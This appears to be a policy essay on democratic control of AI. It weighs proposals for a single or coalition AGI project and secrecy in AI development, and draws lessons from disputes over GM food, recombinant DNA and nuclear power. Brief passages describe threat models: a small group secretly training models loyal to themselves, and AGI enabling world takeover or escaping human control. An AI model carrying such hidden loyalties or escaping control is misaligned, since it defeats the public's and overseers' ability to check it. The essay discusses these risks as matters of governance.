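Some proposals go further than contracts and would merge the leading Western AI developers into one state-backed project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expect a merger to concentrate power in three ways:

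- The project would have more resources than any company has now, and no rival experts who could recognise and expose abuses.
- It would have less reason to sell its best models. Competing companies have to offer good products to attract customers, so the rest of society gets access to powerful AI.
- It would grow closer to the government. A president who has to deal with five companies can pay only limited attention to each.

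At worst, a few people could use the project to seize power. They might train its models to be secretly loyal to them, and no other laboratory would have the skill and independence to find out.

Careful design could reduce these dangers. The government might let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government could reverse such rules whenever it liked. Competition is harder to remove, because a company that stops selling good models loses money straight away.

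Hadshar and Davidson are much less sure about the benefits. A single project would end the race between Western companies, although regulation might slow that race too. China might respond by centralising its own AI work and speeding up. Spies would find a single project harder to break into but would also try harder. They conclude that centralisation is probably bad on balance but stress how uncertain they are.

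Their argument is strongest on information, and the Anthropic case supports it, since the company's independence allowed the public to hear both sides. It is weaker on the pace of development. As in the stag hunt, competing companies each need to trust that the others will pause too, whereas a single project could pause on one person's order. Campaigners would then have only one decision-maker to persuade, though they would first need to know that there was a reason to pause.

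Competition also weakened Anthropic's refusal. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Although having several developers makes it harder for any one of them to dominate the government, it also helps the government find one that will agree to what another has refused.

### A coalition of democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) favours a government-led project, but only on the assumption that whoever first builds AGI might rule the world. This could happen if AGI quickly improved itself into something far more intelligent than people. Its owners could then automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from building a rival.

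On that assumption, a company would be a dangerous owner. Its AI would obey the chief executive or the board, and company law isn't meant for governing a population. A single government could become a dictatorship. The note therefore prefers a coalition of democracies, because the other members could resist one that turned authoritarian. Its rules would be temporary, and members would renegotiate them after a set number of years, as countries did with the satellite organisation Intelsat.

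Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, larger for bigger countries. With one vote per country, around 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could gain control by rapidly creating digital citizens. Fixed shares prevent both problems, but they could become very unfair as populations change.

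The note compares forms of government by how many times more people each represents:

From one ruler to 100 million citizens: 100,000,000 ÷ 1 = 10⁸, or eight factors of ten

From 800 million citizens to 8 billion: 8,000,000,000 ÷ 800,000,000 = 10, or one factor of ten

On this scale, moving from dictatorship to a coalition of democracies matters far more than moving from the coalition to the whole world. The scale may work for measuring the variety of moral views, since the billionth person probably adds fewer new ones than the tenth. But it is a bad measure of political influence, because people without a vote gain nothing from the diversity of those who have one. The second step gives a vote to 7.2 billion people, 72 times as many as the first.

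The note also observes that a private company is the developer least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government could watch it and take it over. This is an argument for keeping the government outside the project, as a regulator that could still step in. The note counters that the government would probably seize a successful company anyway, in a hurry and without allies. Which view is right depends on whether a government could recognise the danger in time and then give up the power it had seized.

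Its conclusions are tentative. They show what would become more desirable if world rule were a serious possibility, and leave out other considerations that might count against them.

### Secrecy and a democratic go-ahead

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. If only a small group inside a company or government knew what the system could do, few independent scientists could look for flaws in the group's safety plan. The group would gain enormous power before anyone else could object.

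His warning applies to companies as well as governments, since both have models that the public has not seen. But an employee who exposes a company's secret usually risks a lawsuit, while one who leaks classified information can go to prison. A government also has better reasons for some secrecy. A state programme could publish its models' test results, including their failures, to help the public judge them. It could still keep secret the weights, the numbers that make a model work, because publishing them would give the models to rivals and criminals.

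Aviv Ovadya, who works on democratic processes for AI, argues that disclosure is not enough and that developers need democratic approval before they build AI that would transform everyone's lives. The Manhattan Project went in the opposite order, with the government building and using the bomb before the public could discuss it.

The demand is hard to put into practice. In a single vote held years in advance, people would have to decide whether to approve something nobody could yet describe. A legislature could instead fund a state programme in stages. Congress, for example, could pay for one model at a time, and would have to publish the test results and then hold a recorded vote before the laboratory could train a stronger one. If Congress did nothing, the programme would stop. The difficulty of passing anything through Congress, which usually frustrates people who want new safety laws,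 would then favour caution.

That procedure would still give only one country's voters a say, and it would not bind a private company or foreign laboratory that kept developing AI.

### Weak elections and people abroad

Where elections are not free, voters cannot hold a state-run AI programme to account by replacing the government that runs it. China's legislature does not remove the country's leaders, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. Citizens can request official information, but the government decides what is secret.

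Chinese officials sometimes respond to the public. The political scientists Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu (2016) sent requests for help to 2,103 county governments, and about a third responded. Counties were considerably more likely to respond if the writer threatened a collective protest or a complaint to higher officials. But the requests were about ordinary local problems, such as finding welfare payments. County officials have no say over a national AI programme, and the leaders who control it need not fear a complaint to their superiors.

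Elections can also weaken while a programme is under way. A government that controlled very capable AI could use it to watch opponents or replace officials who might refuse illegal orders. Inspectors general and committee chairs would matter most then, but the president can dismiss the inspectors, and a loyal majority in Congress can choose the chairs.

Foreigners abroad have no vote, even in a healthy democracy, and American courts generally do not extend constitutional rights to them. They can, however, use the Freedom of Information Act to request unclassified records about the Genesis Mission. Neither side in the Pentagon dispute offered foreigners much protection. Anthropic's restriction covered mass surveillance of Americans, and its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence.

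Forethought's proposed coalition would promise outsiders a large part of AI's benefits and respect for their independence, partly so that they would not attack the project out of fear. Open global investment would offer them shares. Under either plan, outsiders would rely on a promise from the most powerful government or coalition in the world. They would be safer if they also controlled something the project needed. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so Dutch voters could put some pressure on an American AI programme through their own government. Most of the world's voters have no comparable leverage.

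## Genetic engineering and nuclear power: what the public changed

Earlier generations pressured companies and governments over nuclear power, genetically modified food and laboratory work on DNA. Most of these disputes ended decades ago, so we can see which decisions the public changed and how long the changes lasted.

Genetically modified (GM) food allows the closest comparison of how companies and governments respond to the public. It comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered, for example to make a crop survive weedkiller. British people objected to it in supermarkets and later in a national debate that their government organised, and the supermarkets and the government responded very differently.

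### How GM ingredients left British supermarkets

British shoppers accepted GM food at first. In 1996 Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets* reports that the cans were clearly labelled and cost about 18% less than ordinary purée. The Independent's *Experts approve genetically altered tomatoes* reported that the purée had taken half the market in those shops by March 1998.

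American soya caused more trouble because shoppers could not avoid it. Exporters shipped GM and conventional beans mixed together, and manufacturers used soya in many processed foods, at first without labelling it. People also had a recent reason to distrust official assurances about food. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, then admitted in March 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people.

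| Date | Shops and companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | GM tomato purée goes on sale | The EU allows imports of American GM soya |
| March 1998 | Iceland promises own-brand food without GM ingredients | |
| Late 1998 | | The EU stops approving new GM crops; Britain prepares field trials |
| March–April 1999 | Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Tesco and Unilever announce bans | Britain discusses a voluntary pause on planting with the industry |
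| June–July 2003 | | Britain holds the "GM Nation?" debate |
| March 2004 | Bayer abandons its GM maize in Britain | Britain approves the maize in principle |
| 2010–2013 | Most supermarkets drop their bans on GM animal feed | |

Iceland, a frozen-food chain, was the first to pledge GM-free food. Many in the food industry said nobody could guarantee soya free of GM beans, but Farmers Weekly's *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998) reports that the company had found suppliers, mainly in the United States, who would keep GM and non-GM beans apart. Iceland also had a commercial motive, since it wanted to be known as the only large retailer offering the choice. By its own account, republished in GMWatch's *GM food was "foisted on consumers with no real understanding"*, its competitors were indifferent until they saw how customers responded.

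The other chains followed in spring 1999, after scientists argued publicly over the safety of GM potatoes and newspapers took up the phrase "Frankenstein foods". Marks & Spencer said it had listened to its customers, according to The Irish Times' *Marks & Spencer says No to GM food*. Farmers Weekly's *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999) reports that Sainsbury's formed a consortium with Marks & Spencer and several continental chains to find conventional supplies. By December, Houchin (1999), in *Supermarkets raise resistance to GMproduce*, thought shoppers were unlikely to find an own-brand product with a GM ingredient.

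Only a minority of customers had asked supermarkets to remove GM products. Tesco acted after a survey in which one in four wanted them off the shelves, according to Farmers Weekly's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999). Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers demanded the change, but when the Lords asked how many, it turned out to be a small percentage. Even fewer people actively wanted GM food, and removal affected few products, so a supermarket could please its worried customers without annoying the rest. About 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-brand products (0.75%) contained modified soya or maize, according to The Independent.

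The American experience suggests that British supermarkets would not have dropped GM ingredients without public pressure. Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, found that the British movement effectively closed the British market for GM food, while a similar American movement had a negligible effect. The comparison is imperfect because Americans had not lived through mad cow disease, and the two food industries worked differently. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argues that industry structure was a primary reason for the movement's success in Western Europe. In Britain a few chains sold most of the groceries, many under their own names, so each chain could have recipes changed and had its own reputation to protect. The chains cited their customers' opinions, not lost sales, which fits King's finding that boycotts work mainly through publicity.

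No law required the supermarkets to keep their promises, and they did not keep all of them. Several had also refused to sell meat or eggs from pigs and poultry raised on GM feed. Asda dropped this ban in 2010 and Morrisons in 2012, and by 2013 all the other large chains except Waitrose had done the same. The supermarket Iceland said conventional feed had become too expensive to keep separate. Campaigners complained, but The Conversation's contributor, who has little sympathy for them, saw no reaction from shoppers. Own-brand food stayed largely free of GM ingredients, for which cheap alternatives still existed.

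### What 37,000 people told the British government

The government had started its field trials because English Nature, its wildlife adviser, feared that the weedkillers used with GM crops would harm farmland wildlife. The industry agreed to postpone commercial planting until the trials ended. In 2001 an advisory commission recommended a public debate as well, and the government agreed.

GM Nation? ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005), by its official evaluators Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, reports that about 1,000 people attended six large regional meetings and an estimated 20,000 took part in more than 600 meetings overall. People returned about 37,000 feedback forms. Ordinary people also had some say over the questions, because the organisers first held nine small workshops to find out how the public thought about GM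 crops.

The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* gives the budget as £500,000, after the organisers had persuaded the government to double it. Many people still considered this too little. Michael Meacher, an environment minister until the prime minister dismissed him in June 2003, later told The Open University that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate." Because of his dismissal, he was not a neutral witness.

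The great majority of people who filled in the forms opposed GM crops. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), a campaign group's partial reprint of the official report, shows that 54% never wanted the crops grown in the United Kingdom and only 2% would accept them whatever the circumstances. The biotechnology industry replied that "public meetings do not equal public opinion." The evaluators could test this objection because they had commissioned a representative survey of 1,363 people, published in Ipsos MORI's *GM Food*.

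| | Feedback forms | Representative survey |
|---|---|---|
| Overall opposition | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in the UK | 36% opposed GM food |
| Not enough is known about long-term effects on health | 93% agreed | 85% agreed |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% agreed | 56% agreed |

The industry was right that the forms exaggerated public hostility. People in the survey worried about health nearly as much as those who filled in forms, but they saw more possible benefits. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) conclude in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* that opinion was divided and many people were ambivalent. But only 13% of people in the survey supported GM food, so a more representative debate would not have endorsed it either.

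According to McCarthy, the industry also claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. The claim was based on cluster analysis, which groups similar answers, but people can give similar answers simply because they agree. The organisers checked 200 of the written replies for copied text and found it in only three. Their check would miss replies that supporters wrote in their own words at campaigners' urging, although those replies would still express real opinions.

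The organisers also recruited 77 members of the general public to discuss GM crops twice, two weeks apart, and read about them in between. The participants grew more worried about the risks as they learned more, but they preferred delay to a permanent ban. Although 77 people are too few to represent a country, the result gave ministers little reason to think that better information would win the public over.

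On 9 March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced the government's decision to Parliament (Hansard, 2004). She rejected GM beet and oilseed rape as grown in the trials but approved a GM maize for animal feed in principle. She cited the trials for all three decisions and told MPs that nobody had intended the debate as a referendum. A Conservative MP quoted leaked Cabinet committee minutes in which ministers expected that the public was "unlikely to be receptive". Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had a minor influence and found no clear sign of its results in later policy.

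### Why no farmer grew the maize

Three weeks after Beckett's announcement, Bayer CropScience abandoned the approved maize, Chardon LL. The crop still needed changes to its EU consent, a place on the national seed list and approval for its weedkiller. The government also wanted rules to keep GM and conventional crops apart. UK Parliament's *Gm Maize And Co-Existence* (2004), a motion signed by 22 MPs, noted that the Welsh government was reluctant to agree.

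Beckett did not expect any planting before spring 2005, and the EU consent expired in October 2006, so farmers could have counted on two harvests at most. Bayer CropScience (2004) said the undefined conditions meant another "open-ended" delay, which would make a five-year-old variety unprofitable. Mason (2004) reports that Chardon LL had lost its advantage over rival varieties while the controversy delayed it. A company spokesman quoted by eFeedLink (2004) also said that British demand for such maize was "very limited".

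Bayer gave commercial reasons, but public opposition had helped to create them. The controversy had delayed the crop for years, and the government wanted rules against contamination partly because the public feared it. Opposition since the late 1990s therefore probably helped to stop the maize. The six-week debate contributed little, because the delay and the fear of contamination both came before it. It is also unclear whether supermarkets' bans on GM feed helped to stop the maize, since they mostly concerned pigs and poultry and this maize was mainly for cattle.

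EU countries decided together which GM crops to approve, and each approval applied in all of them. A government that wanted to ban an approved crop needed evidence of a risk to health or the environment, and public dislike was not enough. Britain therefore could not have turned the result of GM Nation? directly into a ban. The rules for keeping GM and other crops apart also had legal limits, and Hansard records an MP reminding a minister of this in July 2004.

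The EU's procedures held back GM crops for longer than British ministers might have done. From late 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new ones because several governments, under pressure at home, refused to agree. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the delay broke trade rules. In 2015 the EU changed its law so that countries could refuse to grow an approved crop for broader reasons, including public policy. Seventeen countries did so, along with Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia, but England did not.

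| | Supermarkets, 1998–99 | GM Nation?, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part? | Anyone who bought food there | Anyone who came to a meeting or returned a form |
| What was open to change? | Ingredients in own-brand food | Whether farmers could grow GM crops |
| Who set the question? | Customers and campaigners | An independent board, after listening to small workshops |
| Was the result binding? | No | No |
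| What changed? | Nearly all own-brand food lost its GM ingredients | No decision that anyone has traced to the debate |

The supermarkets responded much better than the debate's sponsors, but they had an easier decision. A chain could change a recipe and keep selling the product, while the government had to consider farmers, scientific advice and European law. Shoppers also had no direct way to protect an organic farm from GM pollen from a neighbouring field. Only public authorities could do that, and the public influenced them more through years of political pressure than through the official debate.

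### Asilomar and Cambridge

An earlier dispute over genetic engineering began among scientists. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. Some feared that altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread disease, so scientists paused certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume.

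Journalists and a few lawyers attended the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, but nobody represented the public. The scientists limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. They agreed to match the safeguards to the danger of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach. The guidelines did not bind private companies that took no NIH money.

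That summer Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments at P3, the second-highest of four safety levels. Two of its biologists, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard, objected. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, sided with them, partly to badger "his old foe, Harvard", according to Time's *Doomsday*. At the city council's request, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology paused P3 research while eight citizens studied the question.

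The members of this review board included a doctor, two nurses, an engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. None of them worked on recombinant DNA. They questioned scientists on both sides for several months, and in January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under stricter rules. The council overrode Vellucci, who wanted to stop the work, and passed an ordinance in February. It went beyond the NIH guidelines in several ways:

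- Every laboratory in the city had to follow the rules, including those of private companies.
- P3 experiments had to use specially weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.
- The city banned experiments at P4, the highest level of danger.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a representative of the community, and a new city committee would oversee the work.

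Time called these standards "only slightly more strict" than the national ones. That is fair for an ordinary university experiment, but the standards also extended the rules to companies, which mattered more as the biotechnology industry grew.

The citizens needed help from scientists, because the council might never have heard of the planned laboratory if Wald and Hubbard had kept quiet. The board also had an advantage over most of the citizens' assemblies on AI, because research had stopped while it deliberated and a council with legal power was waiting for its report. However, the resulting rules applied to only one city, while Asilomar influenced research across the country without any public involvement.

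The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. Most of that growth was due to its universities, but the pause and the ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away.

### Austria's finished but unused power station

In the 1970s Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna. It cost more than 14 billion schillings, or around €1 billion, according to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*. Opposition began with small local groups, one of which sent eight people on a protest march across the country. House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* describes how the opposition spread until the conservative People's Party withdrew its support for the plant in 1977. The next year Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social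 Democrat, agreed to hold a referendum.

On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant by 1,606,308 to 1,576,839, or 50.47% to 49.53% (Zwentendorf, *The year 1978*). The result was binding, so the law that would have authorised the plant did not take effect. In December, parliament banned the production of nuclear power (Nuclear Monitor, *The AAI-Page*, 1998).

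Cost cannot explain this decision. The plant was complete and had its permits, according to PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group, and the strongest argument for opening it was that the country had already spent the money. Running a reactor is comparatively cheap once it is built, so a government that cared only about the budget would have opened the plant.

Party politics is a better rival explanation. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no even if nuclear power did not worry them. Their votes could easily have decided such a close contest. He stayed in office and won the general election six months later with a larger majority. Still, there would have been no referendum without the anti-nuclear movement, so the protesters deserve much of the credit.

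Even after this binding vote, Kreisky and later Social Democratic governments explored ways to open the plant until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended their plans, according to the House of Austrian History. The ban is now part of the Austrian constitution, so a later government cannot quietly drop it the way the supermarkets dropped their promises on animal feed.

### Calvert Cliffs and the price of delay

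American opponents of nuclear power changed how officials decided on a plant more than the decision itself. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to consider environmental damage before they acted. Until then, the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, had evaluated little besides radiation, according to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971). Opponents of a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, also worried about other effects, such as hot water flowing into the bay, and sued the commission.

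In July 1971 an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee against the Atomic Energy Commission in *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971). The judges wrote that the commission could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for opponents to raise environmental problems, but had to examine them itself at every important stage. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) noted that the ruling implicitly put all other federal agencies on notice.

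The Atomic Energy Commission halted licensing for 18 months while it rewrote its rules, according to Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*. The plaintiffs had forced officials to study the environmental effects, but the commission still licensed the first reactor at Calvert Cliffs in 1974, and the plant began producing electricity the next year.

Economics explains the timing of the American nuclear industry's later collapse better than anti-nuclear campaigning does, though campaigners sometimes get the credit. Utilities ordered more reactors in 1973, two years after the ruling, than in any other year. Orders then fell sharply as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive, and utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors. The accident at Three Mile Island, which turned many more Americans against nuclear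 power, did not happen until 1979.

Protest can also create costs, which makes the two hard to separate. Suppose a utility has borrowed $400 million at 8% to build a reactor, and a lawsuit delays its licence by 18 months:

Extra interest = $400 million × 0.08 × 1.5 years = $48 million

The utility would still finish the reactor if it had expected a profit of $200 million, but if it had expected $30 million, it might cancel the project and blame the cost. Delay therefore mostly ends projects that were already weak. Chardon LL was one of these, because the crop was in little demand, had two harvests left and faced newer competitors.

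### Which conditions hold for AI

Campaigners have studied these disputes for lessons about AI. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, examines past efforts to restrain technologies but warns that each case study is based on only two to four hours of research. *Go Mobilize* treats protests against GM crops as a useful comparison for a campaign to pause AI. Four conditions recur in the older cases: an acceptable substitute, someone with the power to refuse, a harm people could picture, and good timing. AI meets some of these conditions, but at different levels of decision-making.

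British shoppers gave up almost nothing when supermarkets substituted conventional soya for GM soya. Tesco said its customers saw no new benefit in GM products. People were more welcoming when genetic engineering offered something they wanted. Sentience Institute found consistently more support for medical biotechnology than for GM food, and Beckett reminded MPs that a million people depended on GM insulin. Austria could give up the Zwentendorf nuclear plant more easily because it had plenty of hydroelectric power.

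A chatbot that helps someone with their work is more like genetically engineered insulin than genetically engineered soya. Users can still switch to a rival's chatbot, and people who object to AI in a hospital or school can ask for a human instead, though that usually costs more. But nobody can offer companies or armies a harmless substitute for a more capable model, because they want the capability itself. This condition is therefore not met for the pace of AI development.

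Supermarkets sold food to shoppers but didn't make GM seeds, so they could refuse GM ingredients without giving up a business of their own. Chatbot companies, by contrast, mostly sell directly to the public, and the large firms that distribute their models, such as Amazon and Google, own shares in AI developers or build rival models. The closest equivalents to the supermarkets are employers, hospitals and schools, which can decline to buy a particular AI product.

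In the genetic engineering and nuclear power cases, public authorities or voters had a specific decision to make. Cambridge could pause laboratory work, Austrian voters could reject a law, and the Atomic Energy Commission could not license a reactor until it had followed the court's instructions. AI developers in the United States generally need no licence to train or release a model, so opponents of a dangerous model have no permit to challenge, although local councils can refuse permits for data centres.

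If governments required approval for new models, even a short delay could be expensive. Chardon LL lost its commercial edge over five years, but an AI model can fall behind its rivals within months. Companies would have equally strong reasons to satisfy whoever granted approval and to lobby against the approval law.

The public did not need a disaster to win. A scientific review in 2003 found no verifiable ill effects from eating GM food, no epidemic had escaped from a Cambridge laboratory, and Austria voted against nuclear power before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. People acted on dangers they could imagine and, in Britain, on their memory of an earlier food scandal. Chernobyl later helped make Austria's decision permanent.

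AI has already caused visible harm, including to the families who sued Character.AI. Such cases make it easier to demand safer products, but they do not necessarily build support for slowing development. A company can respond to complaints about teenagers using chatbots by barring teenagers. People who fear that a future model will escape human control have to describe a danger that today's users have not experienced, as opponents of the Zwentendorf nuclear plant did.

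**Timing.** Zwentendorf's opponents won after the builders had spent all the money but before any household had used the plant's electricity. GM soya was already in British food, but most people did not know they were eating it and did not miss it when it disappeared. Chatbot users would notice if a government took their chatbots away, and some would protest as strongly as the defenders of GPT-4o did.

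Opponents have a better chance against models that companies have not yet released, because nobody outside the company depends on them, however much the company has spent. But the opportunity is short. A company can release a model to millions of people as soon as it finishes testing, and outsiders may not know what the model can do until its release. Austrians, by contrast, could see the power station for years before they voted on it.

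The greatest difference between AI and these earlier technologies is that if public pressure stops one AI developer, a rival can continue. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* objects that earlier campaigners did not face companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or politicians who considered the technology uniquely important to national competitiveness. Even a smaller industry can move its work elsewhere. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German pharmaceutical firms, found that the movement against biotechnology led some of them to shift investment away from domestic projects.

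Whether a technology's spread abroad prevents the public from getting its way depends on what people want. British shoppers wanted food without GM ingredients, and they got it even while farmers in the Americas and China planted more GM crops. Parents who want a safer chatbot for their children can also succeed in one country, because a company can change its product there. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI face a harder task, because their employer may lose business to a foreign competitor that uses it.

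Refusing a technology locally offers the least protection against disasters that cross borders. Austria never opened its nuclear power station, but radioactive rain from Chernobyl still fell on the country in 1986. Voters who fear losing control of AI would need to stop its development in other countries as well as their own.
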